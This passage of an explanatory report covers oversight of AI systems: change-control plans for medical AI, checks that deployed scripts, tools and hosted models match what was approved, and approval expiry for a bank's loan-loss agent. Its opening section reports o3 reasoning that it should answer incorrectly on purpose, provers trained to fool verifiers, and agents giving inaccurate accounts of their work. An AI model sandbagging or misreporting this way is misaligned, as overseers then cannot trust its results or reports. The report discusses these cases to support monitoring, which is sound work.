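Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and this text can contain evidence that appears nowhere else. Kirgis and colleagues cite a 2025 test in which OpenAI's model o3 reasoned that it would be penalised for doing too well on physics questions, and concluded that "we should intentionally answer incorrectly". In another case, o3 considered underperforming but answered honestly, so its answers alone would not have shown that it had considered doing otherwise.

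Stated reasoning can still be wrong or incomplete. The pizza log and the chat summary of the failed experiment were both inaccurate accounts of what an agent had done. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also cite research that found a model's explanations may not match the process that produced its output.

A stated plan to cheat therefore gives a reviewer good reason to investigate, but the absence of such a plan is weaker evidence of honesty. The o3 cases can't show how often models omit their real reasons, because researchers found those cases by reading what the model wrote.

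Training can make the text less reliable. Kirchner and colleagues also trained provers only to convince the verifier, whether or not their answers were correct. These provers learned to write solutions that convinced verifiers from the early rounds but were wrong more than 80% of the time. Rewarding agents for reasoning that reviewers like could plausibly have the same effect.

The bank should compare the agent's statements with records that the agent can't write. If the agent states that it graded 5,000 borrowers once, with one request each, the provider's bill should list 5,000 requests. A bill for 15,000 would show the repeated grading, but not why the agent kept the lowest total. The agent's stated reasoning may be the only evidence the bank has for that.

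## Authorising later changes in advance

Six months after the committee approves the loan-loss forecast, the provider releases a newer model that reads scanned notes better. The bank can keep the old model, put the forecast through a full review with the new one, or follow rules the committee agreed in advance for such updates.

Keeping the old model preserves what the committee approved, including its known faults, but only until the provider withdraws it. Reviewing every update in full is more thorough, but it takes up the validators' time, and an improvement may wait months for a meeting. Rules agreed in advance avoid that wait if the committee can already describe an acceptable update.

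Regulators of medical devices have done the most work on the third option. The FDA had authorised more than 1,500 AI-enabled devices by June 2026, according to *AEGIS*, a proposal for supervising medical AI after release. Makers generally lock these devices once they are on the market, though new patient data could improve many of them.

### The FDA's predetermined change control plan

A *predetermined change control plan* lists changes a manufacturer may later make to a device without a new application, and the tests each change must pass. The FDA reviews the plan with the device. Congress wrote such plans into law in December 2022. The agency's current guidance for AI devices is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), issued that August. A law firm's summary, Brown and Szewczyk's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025), describes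 the same three-part plan as the FDA's December 2024 version.

The first part, the *description of modifications*, names each planned change. The FDA wants a short list of specific changes that the maker can test, such as retraining on more data or accepting images from another make of scanner. The maker also states how often it expects to update the device and whether every hospital will get the same version. It may propose a device that retrains itself, although the FDA considers such devices more complex and suggests setting firm limits on how far they can change.

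The *modification protocol* explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. The maker has to set the pass marks in advance and keep the test data away from its developers. If an update fails, the maker must record the failure and must not release the update. It may repeat the test if it finds that the failure was unrelated to the planned change.

The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined with the others. Retraining an alarm to ignore small disturbances might be safe, and so might connecting it to a cheaper sensor, but the two changes together could make it miss a faint signal.

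These plans are optional, and they cover only changes that would otherwise require a new application. A maker can fix a spelling mistake on a screen without a plan.

#### What a plan can't include

A planned change must keep the device within its intended use. It must generally also keep to the same medical conditions and patients, because the FDA finds it hard to judge in advance whether a device would be safe for new conditions or patients. In one of the agency's examples, software helps doctors assess skin lesions from photographs, and the plan lets the maker add smartphones whose cameras meet a minimum standard. The plan does not cover heat-sensing cameras, which it never mentioned, or a version for patients to use themselves, which would bring unassessed risks.

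For a change that is not in the plan, the maker has to follow the FDA's ordinary rules, which often require a new application. A new application is also likely to be needed if the change is in the plan but the maker departs from the agreed method. In another of the FDA's examples, a maker has permission to retrain ventilator software for one group of patients, but needs a new application because it has to use a different method from the planned one to establish the right answers. A device that departs from its plan is generally "adulterated and misbranded" in law, so the FDA may seize it or go to court to stop its sale. Changing the plan generally requires a new application too.

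#### What users are told

The FDA recommends that makers tell users in the labelling that the device uses machine learning and has an authorised plan. After an update, the labelling should describe the change, the evidence for it and the device's current performance. It should not describe changes the maker has not yet made, because a doctor might rely on a feature that isn't there. A public summary should list the planned changes, the tests and the pass marks, leaving out trade secrets.

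### One update from start to finish

The FDA's first example is software for intensive care. It reads a patient's heart signals, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when the patient becomes unstable. The maker wants to retrain it to give fewer false alarms without missing many more real emergencies.

The plan requires false alarms to fall significantly. It also limits how far *sensitivity*, the share of real emergencies that the software catches, may fall below that of the original device. The FDA uses letters in place of figures, so suppose the original catches 90% and the plan allows a loss of less than two percentage points.

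The maker collects new data, retrains the model and tests it on separate data. The new version raises fewer false alarms and catches 89.6% of emergencies. Compared with the original, the change in that percentage plausibly lies between a loss of 1.5 points and a gain of 0.7. The update passes because the whole range is better than a two-point loss. If the maker had tested fewer patients, the range might have run from a loss of 2.5 points to a gain of 1.7. The update would then have failed, even though it caught the same 89.6% of emergencies, because the test would not have ruled out an unacceptable loss. Statisticians call this a *non-inferiority test*, and the permitted loss is its *margin*.

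The maker then updates the labelling, informs the hospitals and files the results in its own quality records. It does not send the FDA a new application.

In the FDA's extension of the example, the maker retrains the model again and notices that it can now predict instability before it starts. The maker wants to advertise this, but needs a new application because the plan has no method for testing predictions. Doctors would use a forecast differently from an alarm, and a false forecast could lead them to treat a stable patient.

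### A real update

Fibresolve is software that helps doctors recognise idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a serious scarring of the lungs. Its first version used only chest scans. Under its plan for later changes, the maker added a second model that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and kept the first for patients without that information.

Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. Some of the authors work for IMVARIA, which makes the system.

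| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease whom the software identified, out of 83 | 34 | 37 |
| Other patients whom it wrongly flagged, out of 217 | 29 | 26 |

Version 2 may be no better, since differences this small could be due to chance. But the plan only required that it be no more than 10 percentage points worse. The plausible range for the change in sensitivity ran from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 9.1, so the update passed easily.

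The margin was generous for software that originally found only 41% of cases. A version that found about four fewer patients than version 1 would probably also have passed the non-inferiority test. But the plan also held version 2 to the performance targets set for the original device, which might have stopped such an update.

Testing both versions on the same patients makes the comparison fairer, because neither gets easier cases. But if the maker tests a dozen candidates on these 300 patients and releases the best, its score may be partly due to luck with this group. The FDA therefore asks makers who reuse test data how they will prevent developers from learning too much about it.

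### How many devices have plans

Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, looked for plans among 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. They found 43 (5.4%), as Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. Both experienced makers and those with little experience of the FDA had obtained plans, so the procedure did not seem to exclude either group. Dabek and colleagues concluded that unidentified barriers were keeping the number low.

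Other studies give different counts. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports plans for 28 of 168 devices from 2024, including 15 in radiology. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* counts 34 radiology devices with plans up to April 2026, and 22 of those date from 2025, which leaves at most 12 for 2024. Inconsistent public records may be one reason for the difference. For nine of the 34 radiology devices, the FDA's database did not match the device's own summary, and the researchers had to decide between them by hand. All three studies find that most AI devices have no plan.

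The published summaries of these plans are often incomplete. Dabek and colleagues found all four elements they looked for (the list of changes, the protocol, the impact assessment and the method for notifying users) in 72% of cases. In the radiology study, summaries scored an average of five out of eight for completeness. None described continuous monitoring of the device's performance or specified how much decline would trigger retraining. The full plans may contain these details, but a hospital that reads only the summary can't tell.

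### How passing updates can add up to a decline

Small permitted losses can add up in a device, as they could in the bank's default rates. Suppose the intensive-care alarm's plan had compared each update only with the version before it, and allowed a loss of one percentage point each time. If the original caught 90% of emergencies, five updates could each pass and leave an alarm that caught only 85%. It would miss 15 in every 100 emergencies, compared with 10 for the original. Statisticians call this gradual decline *bio-creep*.

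The remedy is again to compare every update with the original. But that comparison alone can let the maker undo an earlier improvement. If one update raised sensitivity from 90% to 95%, a later one could drop back to 90% and still match the original. The FDA therefore recommends testing each update against both the original and the latest version.

#### Sharing out the risk of error

Decline can also get through by chance. A typical test has up to a 5% chance of passing an update that is just bad enough to deserve rejection. If the maker tests *k* such updates on fresh data each time, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^*k*. The maker can instead treat the 5% as a budget for the whole plan. If it expects 20 updates, it can allow each test a 0.25% chance of error:

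| Bad updates tested | Chance that at least one passes, at 5% per test | The same chance, at 0.25% per test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.25% |
| 5 | 23% | 1.2% |
| 10 | 40% | 2.5% |
| 20 | 64% | 4.9% |

A maker that doesn't know how many updates it will make can use half the budget on the first test, half of the remainder on the second, and so on, so the budget never runs out. This requires more data. The stricter test in the table needs a little over twice as many cases to keep the chance of passing at 80% for an update that is as good as the original.

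Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, used simulations to compare policies that limit the overall rate of error with simpler ones that do not. Bio-creep occurred regularly under the simple policies. Two policies that limited the error rate kept bio-creep under control and still approved most of the improvements that the simple policies would have let through. Real makers may behave differently from simulated ones, but the basic problem would arise in practice too, because the chance of error accumulates over repeated tests.

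*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that these safeguards work only if the data keep coming from the same kind of patients under the same conditions. But hospitals buy new scanners and treat new populations, and the maker may change how it designs updates after seeing earlier results. The paper therefore develops approval policies meant to control errors even when the data shift.

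A shift can also make comparison with the original less useful. If the original alarm catches only 80% of emergencies among today's patients, an update that catches 79.5% is within a one-point margin. But doctors may be relying on a rate close to the old 90%, so a plan also needs a fixed minimum, like the performance targets in Fibresolve's plan.

#### Creep from one product to the next

Many American devices reach the market because their makers show that they are substantially equivalent to one already on sale. If the older device has changed under a pre-authorised plan, the law requires the new device to match the version that existed before those changes. A run of slightly worse updates therefore does not automatically lower the standard for competitors. But once the FDA has cleared an updated version in a later application, that version can serve as the comparison, and a rival's product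 could continue the decline.

### The European approach

The EU's AI Act has a similar exemption. A provider of a high-risk AI system must put it through a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements, and repeat the assessment after a *substantial modification*. Article 3(23) defines this as a change the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. For systems that keep learning in use, Article 43(4) exempts changes that the provider settled in advance and described in the technical documentation.

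As in the United States, a maker can therefore avoid a later review by doing more work before the first one. But *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act doesn't say how precisely a provider must describe the planned changes. One assessor might accept "periodic retraining on new data", while another might demand the kind of protocol the FDA expects. The Act's definition also has no direct counterpart in the EU's medical device law, which deals with changes mainly through makers' quality systems and the outside bodies that certify devices. A maker of medical AI therefore has to answer two differently worded questions about the same update. A plan written for the FDA would be a sensible starting point for both, since the paper calls such plans the most developed model available.

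### Who judges an update

Under a plan, the maker tests an update and decides whether it has passed and can be released, a decision a regulator would otherwise make. When the maker later applies for another change, the FDA expects a summary of the updates made under the plan but doesn't intend to review again whether they were adequate. The maker has a commercial interest in the update passing, and outsiders may not notice a poor decision. *AEGIS* points out that the FDA's database of adverse events can't capture a gradual decline in performance, because no one has to report such a decline as an event.

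The regulator still controls the test under such a plan, because it approves the method and the pass mark before anyone knows the result. The maker therefore can't lower the standard to rescue a disappointing update. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a study of weaknesses in AI governance, praises these plans in particular because they set the limits of acceptable change beforehand. Even without a plan, makers have considerable discretion, since they initially decide whether a change is significant enough to need a new application.

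The defence works well for the intensive-care alarm, where the result is a count of emergencies caught and missed. It is weaker when passing depends on opinion, for example if a maker asks a language model to judge which of two updates writes better clinical notes. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) observes that the FDA requires makers to justify how they establish the right answers, but sets no threshold for how reliable an AI judge must be. The paper proposes that makers should document an independent clinical evaluation of any update an AI judge picks. There was also little experience to draw on, because the FDA had not authorised any generative AI device as of April 2026, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*.

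A reviewer that holds the test data and runs the tests itself can remove much of the conflict of interest while keeping the speed of a plan. This is realistic for a bank, whose validators work in the same building as the analysts, but it would be a large job for the FDA, which deals with hundreds of makers.

### A plan for the loan-loss forecast

The bank's plan could cover the changes that staff can foresee:

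| Change | When staff may make it without the committee |
|---|---|
| Move to a new version of the hosted model | It agrees with credit officers' grades nearly as often as both the approved model and the current one |
| Reword the prompt | The same test |
| Re-estimate the default rates | Every rate stays within half a percentage point of the one the committee approved |
| Use the grades to refuse credit | Never, because this is a new purpose |

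For the first two changes, the validators need a set of borrowers' notes that credit officers have graded and the analysts have never seen. They should save the approved model's grades for those notes now, because the provider may have withdrawn the model by the time they want to compare it with a later one.

The plan must define "nearly as often" as a number, which determines how many notes the officers must grade. Suppose the plan allows agreement with the officers to fall by two percentage points, and for 10% of borrowers only one of the two models agrees with them. The validators then need about 1,550 graded notes to give an equally good new model an 80% chance of passing, with a 5% risk of error per test. If they spread that 5% over 20 updates, they need about 3,300. With only 300 notes, even at 5% per test, the allowed loss would have to be about 4.5 points. The committee may decide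 that this loss is too large for a forecast that goes into the accounts. It would then have to pay for more grading or review each new model itself.

The plan should also limit how much an update can change the final figure. A new model could match the officers' grades as often as the old one but err towards leniency, giving grade 3 to borrowers who deserve grade 4. The validators could run both models on the current loan book and send the update to the committee if total expected loss moves by more than, say, 5%. Even if the change is an improvement, somebody should explain it before it reaches the accounts.

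The plan depends on testing the new model before the forecast uses it. If the provider changes the model behind the same name without telling the bank, the plan never takes effect.

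## Checking that what runs is what was approved

A plan for later changes works only if the bank notices them. The bank can detect changes to the script and its packages by comparing files. It has no file to compare for the hosted model, so it has to compare the model's answers.

### From the reviewed script to the running one

| Step | What can go wrong | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The bank stores the approved script | Someone edits it | A hash |
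| The bank accepts a file as approved | The approval is forged | A signature |
| A developer turns source code into an installable package | The package contains something the source doesn't | A reproducible build |
| An installer fetches the script's dependencies | It picks versions nobody tested | Version pins |
| The scheduler starts the monthly job | It runs a different copy | A check at the moment of execution |
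| The script contacts a hosted model or tool | The provider has changed it | A comparison of responses |

A *hash* is a short fingerprint that software computes from a file's contents. SHA-256, a common method, gives 64 characters for a file of any length. Even changing one letter to a capital produces a visibly different hash: the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. If the committee's minutes include the hash of the approved script, anyone can compare it with the hash of the running copy. People who can edit the script must not be able to edit the minutes, or they could change the script and replace the recorded hash to match. The hashes would also match if the approved script had a flaw, such as skipping borrowers with missing notes.

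A *digital signature* adds evidence of who approved the file. The committee's secretary signs the hash with a secret key, and the scheduler checks the signature with the matching public key. Nobody without the secret key can sign a changed script. But an old script's signature stays valid after the committee replaces the script, so the scheduler must also check that the script is the current version.

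The package that people install may differ from the source code that reviewers read, as it did in 2024 for XZ, a widely used compression tool. With a *reproducible build*, anyone who follows the same instructions with the same source gets an identical package, so they can detect such differences by comparing hashes. Many builds are not reproducible for harmless reasons, such as storing the time of the build in the package, and developers have to remove those differences first.

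A *version pin* makes the installer use exactly one version of a dependency. Pinning only the packages that a script names is not enough. In the project where three listed packages grew to 52, pinning only those three could have left most of the others free to change. A *lock file* solves this by listing the exact version of every package, usually with its hash.

The scheduler should check the file as it starts the job, to close the gap between check and use that Bishop and Dilger described. It should read the file once, compute the hash of what it read, and run those same bytes. The bank can also start a container from an image identified by its hash, since an image's name may later refer to a different image.

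### Tools that changed under the same version

These checks cover files that the bank holds, but agents also call tools that depend on outside services. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how stable such tools are. It tested 59 read-only tools from 16 published servers, which offer tools to agents through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol. It sent each tool fixed inputs and recorded the responses, then repeated this 11 more times over 11 weeks.

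Seven of the 59 tools changed their responses, although every server's recorded version stayed the same. The researchers scored each difference from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different) and counted a tool as changed only if its responses differed by more than they had varied at the start.

| Tools | What changed | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Three weather tools | Current conditions, forecasts and air quality | New weather data, as intended |
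| One tool that recommends Amazon cloud documentation | The score rose from 0.10 after a day to 0.54 after 22 days and 1.00 after 55 | The online service behind the tool; the exact reason is unknown |
| Two file tools and one reference tool | The form of error messages | A reinstall that brought in a different version of a shared library |

Pinning a server's version can leave the libraries it depends on free to change. The researchers had to reinstall four servers during the study and asked for the same versions as before. But the toolkit behind the servers accepted any version of a data-checking library within a range that spanned two major versions, so the installer selected the version. The researchers had not recorded which version it replaced. A lock file would have kept the old library, but it would not have affected the documentation tool, whose answers came from a remote service.

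None of the seven changes suggests malice, and tools that report the weather or today's exchange rate should give different answers over time. The bank therefore has to decide which responses should stay fixed. For example, a tool that looks up a borrower's balance as of 31 October should give the same answer in December, unless someone has corrected the records.

The tester's computer can also cause a false alarm. One file tool started listing an extra folder after somebody renamed a folder on the researchers' machine. Chen and colleagues excluded that tool and two others whose apparent changes came from the test software. They had also chosen free servers from reputable publishers, so seven in 59 is not an estimate for agent tools in general.

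### Comparing responses with a stored reference

The same researchers turned this kind of comparison into a check that software can make before an agent uses a tool:

1. When the bank approves a tool, the software generates valid inputs, called *probes*, and stores the tool's responses.
2. It removes details that should vary, such as timestamps and request numbers, and puts the remaining fields in a standard order.
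3. Before a later use, it sends a secret random selection of the probes and scores how far each response differs from the stored one.
4. It refuses the tool if the average score is too high. If several tools could be the approved one, it picks the closest match, or none if two are nearly tied.

The number of probes depends on how different a wrong tool is. Suppose there are *N* candidates, including the approved tool. The margin γ is the smallest gap between a wrong tool's true average score and the approved tool's. With *m* independent probes, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that a measured average is off by γ/2 or more to 2e^(−*m*γ²/2). The chance that this happens to any of the *N* candidates is at most *N* times as large. If it happens to none of them, the approved tool has the lowest average. To keep the chance of a wrong choice below δ, the software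 therefore needs

*m* > (2/γ²) × ln(2*N*/δ)

For a 5% chance of error, this gives:

| Candidates | Probes if the margin is 0.5 | Probes if the margin is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 738 |
| 10 | 48 | 1,199 |
| 100 | 67 | 1,659 |

The top row shows the bank's usual case, a single tool that the software either accepts or refuses. Extra candidates add little work, but a margin one-fifth as large requires 25 times as many probes.

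These are worst-case figures. If a tool always gives the same answer to the same input, one different response is enough to prove a change. If a new release changes the answers to 5% of inputs, 59 random probes have a 95% chance of including at least one of those inputs. In one test with altered tools, exact comparison needed 64 probes to catch every change that the probes could reach, while comparing average scores needed 512.

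The software cannot detect some changes, however many probes it sends. One tool in that test did calculations on a table of numbers that the user had already created and named. The automatic probes used made-up names, so the original and the altered tool both returned an error saying that no such table existed. A tool could also return the right balance while sending a copy somewhere else, and its responses would look normal. If the stored responses are wrong, the check will pass a tool that repeats the error and flag one that corrects it. Within these limits, the method can also expose a tool that somebody has deliberately swapped.

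Too few probes can make the check almost useless. Chen and colleagues applied one fixed rule, with at most 32 probes per tool, to the last round of their 11-week study. The rule refused only three of the seven changed tools. Of the four it accepted, three had a single stored probe and the fourth had varied too much from the start.

### One approved call with two meanings

A tool can also change after a person approves a call but before the call runs. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (Kim and Kang, 2026) gives an example from the tool server of GitHub, a service where programmers store code in repositories. If a call to create a repository doesn't specify who can see it, release 1.4.0 makes the repository private, while release 1.3.0 makes it public.

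Suppose an agent's model, given the description for 1.4.0, correctly leaves the setting out, and a person approves the call. If the operator then goes back to 1.3.0, the same call creates a public repository. The call is unchanged and valid under both releases, so its hash would still match. When the researchers simulated such a rollback, every waiting call would have created a public repository. They recorded the requests locally and created no real repositories.

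One experiment used an artificial tool to test what can change while a call waits at a permission prompt. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a call that named no recipient, because the tool had a safe default. While the call waited for permission, an update changed the default. Across four patterns of update, all 12 waiting calls used the new default. Six control calls, with no update or a compatible one, did what the person had approved. Reading a prompt carefully leaves more time for such an update than approving it immediately.

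*ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) proposes that toolmakers sign each tool's definition, which includes its description, accepted inputs and permissions. The agent's software would store a hash of the approved definition and ask the user to approve the tool again if the definition changed. This would catch a new description or a request for more access, but the program behind a tool can change while its definition stays the same. Kim and Kang found such a case in DBHub, a tool for querying databases. Release 0.22.2 let a call alter data in "read-only" mode, and release 0.22.6 refused the same call. The loan-loss agent's read-only database account would stop the call from altering data under either release.

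#### Keeping a call with the release that shaped it

Kim and Kang's remedy ties each call to the tool release that the model saw:

1. When the model writes a call, the agent's software records the exact release and its configuration, along with the effects that the call may have.
2. It may also record one other release, if an analysis of that release's source code finds that this particular call would stay within the same limits.
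3. The call runs on the original release if possible, and on the alternative only after the operator has fully retired the original.
4. Just before the call takes effect, a final check confirms that the program and its configuration are the recorded ones. If they aren't, the agent has to write a new call and get any approval it needs.

The researchers tried this on six calls approved under release 1.4.0, then replaced that release with 1.3.0. Three of the calls explicitly set the repository to private, and three left the setting out.

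| Policy | Calls stating "private" that ran | Calls omitting it that ran | Public repositories | Calls needing new approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse every call on 1.3.0 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Allow every call on 1.3.0 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Kim and Kang's method | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 3 |

The trial used calls chosen to show the difference, so it can't measure how much time the method would save in practice. The method also takes work to set up, because an expert has to describe how each tool's code handles a call. The descriptions of four tools covered 29 of 32 releases without needing changes. In the other three releases, the developers had reorganised the code, so the software referred those releases to a person.

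Refusing every call on a release other than the approved one was just as safe in the trial. For a bank that runs one forecast a month, asking for approval again is probably less work than analysing each tool's source code.

An even simpler remedy is to state every setting explicitly. The calls that specified "private" stayed private under both releases. The bank's agent should likewise specify the reporting date, the database and the output folder, even where the defaults are right today. This works only if the tool applies the setting. An older release of Microsoft's tool server for its Azure cloud ignored the option that controls public network access.

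### Skills that go out of date

Agents also follow *skills*, which are reusable written procedures, such as instructions for installing a program or preparing a monthly report. A skill may match its approved hash and still fail because a web address, package or login method has changed. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) examined 49 real skills for programming work and confirmed at least one such change in 22 of them.

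The monitor SkillGuard uses a language model to decide which details a skill depends on, then checks those against public sources such as package registries. It ignores a version number in a comment but checks the same number in an installation command. Checking every detail gave false alarms on 40% of the unaffected skills in the benchmark, while SkillGuard gave none in 599 cases.

On the 49 real skills, SkillGuard caught 12 of the 22 that had gone out of date. It also flagged two others, which reviewers first counted as false alarms but later judged to be real changes. The ten it missed are a reason to also run a skill on a test case, since some changes show up only when an agent follows the instructions.

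### Hosted models behind a fixed name

Providers often offer dated names that each refer to one version of a model, as well as aliases, such as OpenAI's "chat-latest", that can be moved to another version. *LLM Code Smells* (2026) recommends pinning a hosted model by its dated name, for example "gpt-4o-2024-11-20" instead of "gpt-4o". But customers never receive the model's weights and can't compute their hash, so they have to trust the provider not to change the model behind that name.

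Versions of the same model can differ greatly. In an early comparison, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) tested whether two versions of GPT-4 could identify prime numbers. The March 2023 version was right 84.0% of the time and the June version 51.1%. Half of the numbers were prime, and the June version called almost every number composite. GPT-3.5 improved over the same months, from 49.6% to 76.2%. The two GPT-4 versions had separate dated names, so the change, which people often cite as a silent one, would have surprised only customers using an alias that moved from one version to the other.

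#### Testing for a substituted model

When several companies host the same openly published model, a customer can compare each company's answers with those of the original. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared responses from hosted versions of Meta's Llama models with responses to the same prompts from the weights Meta had published, and tested whether both sets could plausibly have come from the same model. In summer 2024, 11 of 31 hosted versions failed. Each test cost less than $1. A version may fail because, for example, the host stored the weights less precisely to save money or made a mistake in its settings.

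*DiFR* (2025) describes a related test that compares one answer from the hosted model with about 100 from a copy on the tester's own computer. A bank that uses a closed model can't run a copy, but it can use the grades it saved at approval as the reference. This would reveal a later change, but not whether the bank had the right model to begin with.

#### How often hosted models change

Repeated tests can be very cheap. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" and asked for one *token*, a word or part of a word. Some services also return the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, so the researchers looked for a lasting shift in their averages. Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year at OpenAI's prices for its GPT-4.1 model.

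Researchers monitored 189 hosted models for over four months in 2025 and found 37 suspected changes, affecting 29 of the models. They found none in the 19 models on OpenAI's own service. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two would not give details, although one of those said it made changes regularly. Only 23% of the models they could reach on OpenRouter, a large marketplace, returned the probabilities needed for this monitoring.

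Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, removed that requirement by searching for prompts where a model's two likeliest first words were almost tied. Even with randomness set to its minimum, the model sometimes gave one word and sometimes the other, and a tiny change to the model was enough to make it settle on one. Over 23 days, 8 of 53 hosted models showed a lasting change of this kind. One of these changes matched a public notice from the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for a small Mistral model to another model twice its size.

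A model's behaviour can change even if its weights don't. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, list other causes, including new hardware, different software and less precise arithmetic. They monitored one version of Kimi K2 at several providers in November 2025. It was completely stable at Moonshot, which makes it, but at another provider nearly every check detected a change. When they flagged a change at a third provider in December, the provider confirmed that it had switched hardware after a machine failed.

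Dated or fixed names don't rule out such changes. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that when a Claude model's moral judgements were tested, one measure of bias had halved while a related one stayed exactly the same. The model had also begun to refuse two questions about veterinary care. Anthropic's documentation states that the company does not update the weights or configuration behind an existing name. The paper concludes that "pinned weights are not pinned behavior". A single average score could have hidden the change, because only some of the measures moved.

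The evidence for a silent change to a dated OpenAI model is weaker. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports that gpt-4o-2024-08-06, acting as a judge of other AI agents, strongly influenced their preferences in May 2026 but had no measurable influence in June. The researchers had checked that the procedure and the model's name were unchanged, so they inferred a silent update. They had only eight runs from each month and no confirmation from OpenAI, so a change elsewhere in the system remains possible. The probability tracking had found no change in the same model on OpenAI's service in the second half of 2025.

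#### Telling a change from ordinary variation

Before the bank treats a different grade as evidence of an update, it needs to know how often the same version of the model gives a different grade when asked again. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Chen, Zaharia and Zou reported that repeat answers from the same version differed in 2.8% of cases in one comparison and 7.0% in another.

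The bank can measure this on the day of approval by having the model grade the same 300 borrowers' notes twice. Suppose 15 grades, or 5%, differ between the two runs. Chance could then easily explain a later run that differs from the original in 22 grades. It would be hard to explain 40 differences that way, so the bank should ask the provider what has changed.

The quick tests are useful as an early warning, but they can't replace this one. New hardware might shift the probabilities after the letter "x" without changing any borrower's grade. A reworded system instruction might make the model more lenient without changing the first word of most answers. Even when the grades clearly change, the bank has to compare them with grades from its own credit officers to find out whether they have become better or worse.

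## Deciding when an approval lapses

If the monthly check shows that the hosted model's grades have changed, somebody has to decide whether the committee's approval still stands. This is much easier if the committee set the conditions for lapse when it approved the loan-loss forecast. If it recorded only "approved" in its minutes, staff can go on running the forecast for years, because they don't have to stop on any particular date or after any particular event.

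### Four ways to keep an approval current

Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a proposed method for authorising AI systems, distinguishes four kinds of continuing review. The bank could use all of them:

| Activity | In the loan-loss forecast | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review on a fixed date | The committee reconsiders the whole forecast every six months | Slow changes and assumptions that nobody has revisited | Anything that goes wrong between the dates |
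| Continuous monitoring | Software has the model regrade 300 stored notes before each monthly run | A measure that crosses a limit set in advance | Faults that nobody chose to measure |
| Scheduled challenge test | Every quarter, a validator deletes one borrower's notes in a test copy | Alarms and safeguards that have stopped working | Failures unlike the planted ones |
| Re-review after an event | The provider announces a new model | Evidence that a known change has made out of date | Changes that nobody reports |

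Banks already do some of this, because American guidance calls for ongoing monitoring of models. Challenge tests are easier to neglect. If the monthly check has raised no alarm for a year, the model may be stable or the check may be broken. A validator can test the check by feeding it grades from a different model and seeing whether it raises an alarm.

An event need not cancel all the evidence behind an approval. In Srivastava's method, each piece of evidence lists the components it depends on, and how heavily. The size of a change then determines what happens to that evidence:

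| How much the evidence depends on the changed component | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critically | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| Moderately | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Slightly | No effect | No effect | Review |

"Review" means that a person confirms the evidence still holds. "Retest" means that staff must repeat the test by a deadline, and until then the evidence can support the existing approval but not a wider one. If the bank moves to a new hosted model, which is a major change, the comparison with credit officers' grades becomes invalid because it depends critically on the model. The bank can keep its proof that every loan appears once in the results, whatever the model replies, because that proof doesn't depend on the model.

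The table covers one change at a time, so Srivastava advises organisations to set a separate limit on accumulated patches. Nobody has tested whether the method improves decisions. Its worked example is an invented customer-refund agent, and its intervals are illustrative defaults.

### An approval that expires

The committee could put its conditions into one paragraph. The names and version numbers here are invented:

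> On 15 December 2026 the Model Review Committee approved version 1.4 of the loan-loss script, version 3 of its prompt and the hosted model Grader-2026-09, with the hashes, settings, packages and permissions in the attached inventory. The bank may use them to estimate monthly losses on its loan book but may not use the grades to refuse credit. Maria Lind, head of credit risk, owns the forecast. She must suspend it and tell the committee within one working day if a hash does not match, if the provider announces a change to the model, if 30 or more of the 300 reference notes get a different grade from the one on file, if scanned notes exceed 5% of the book, or if anyone gives the agent a new permission. A change that passes the committee's plan for later updates does not suspend the forecast. During a suspension, the bank will use the old forecast. This approval expires on 31 May 2027 unless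 the committee signs a new one.

The trigger for scanned notes covers changes in the bank's business that make the committee's evidence out of date even though the script and the model stay the same. Buying a lender with paper notes is one example.

The sentence about the old forecast makes the triggers easier to obey. If an alarm sounds on the last day of the quarter and the bank has no other way to produce the figure, the owner will be under heavy pressure to explain the alarm away.

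The expiry date allows six month-end runs and falls within Srivastava's default limit of 180 days for a system with serious possible consequences, working controls and current evidence. Under the same method, an approval cannot outlast any evidence it depends on. If the officers' comparison were good only until March, the approval would also have to end in March.

### Audits of frontier AI developers

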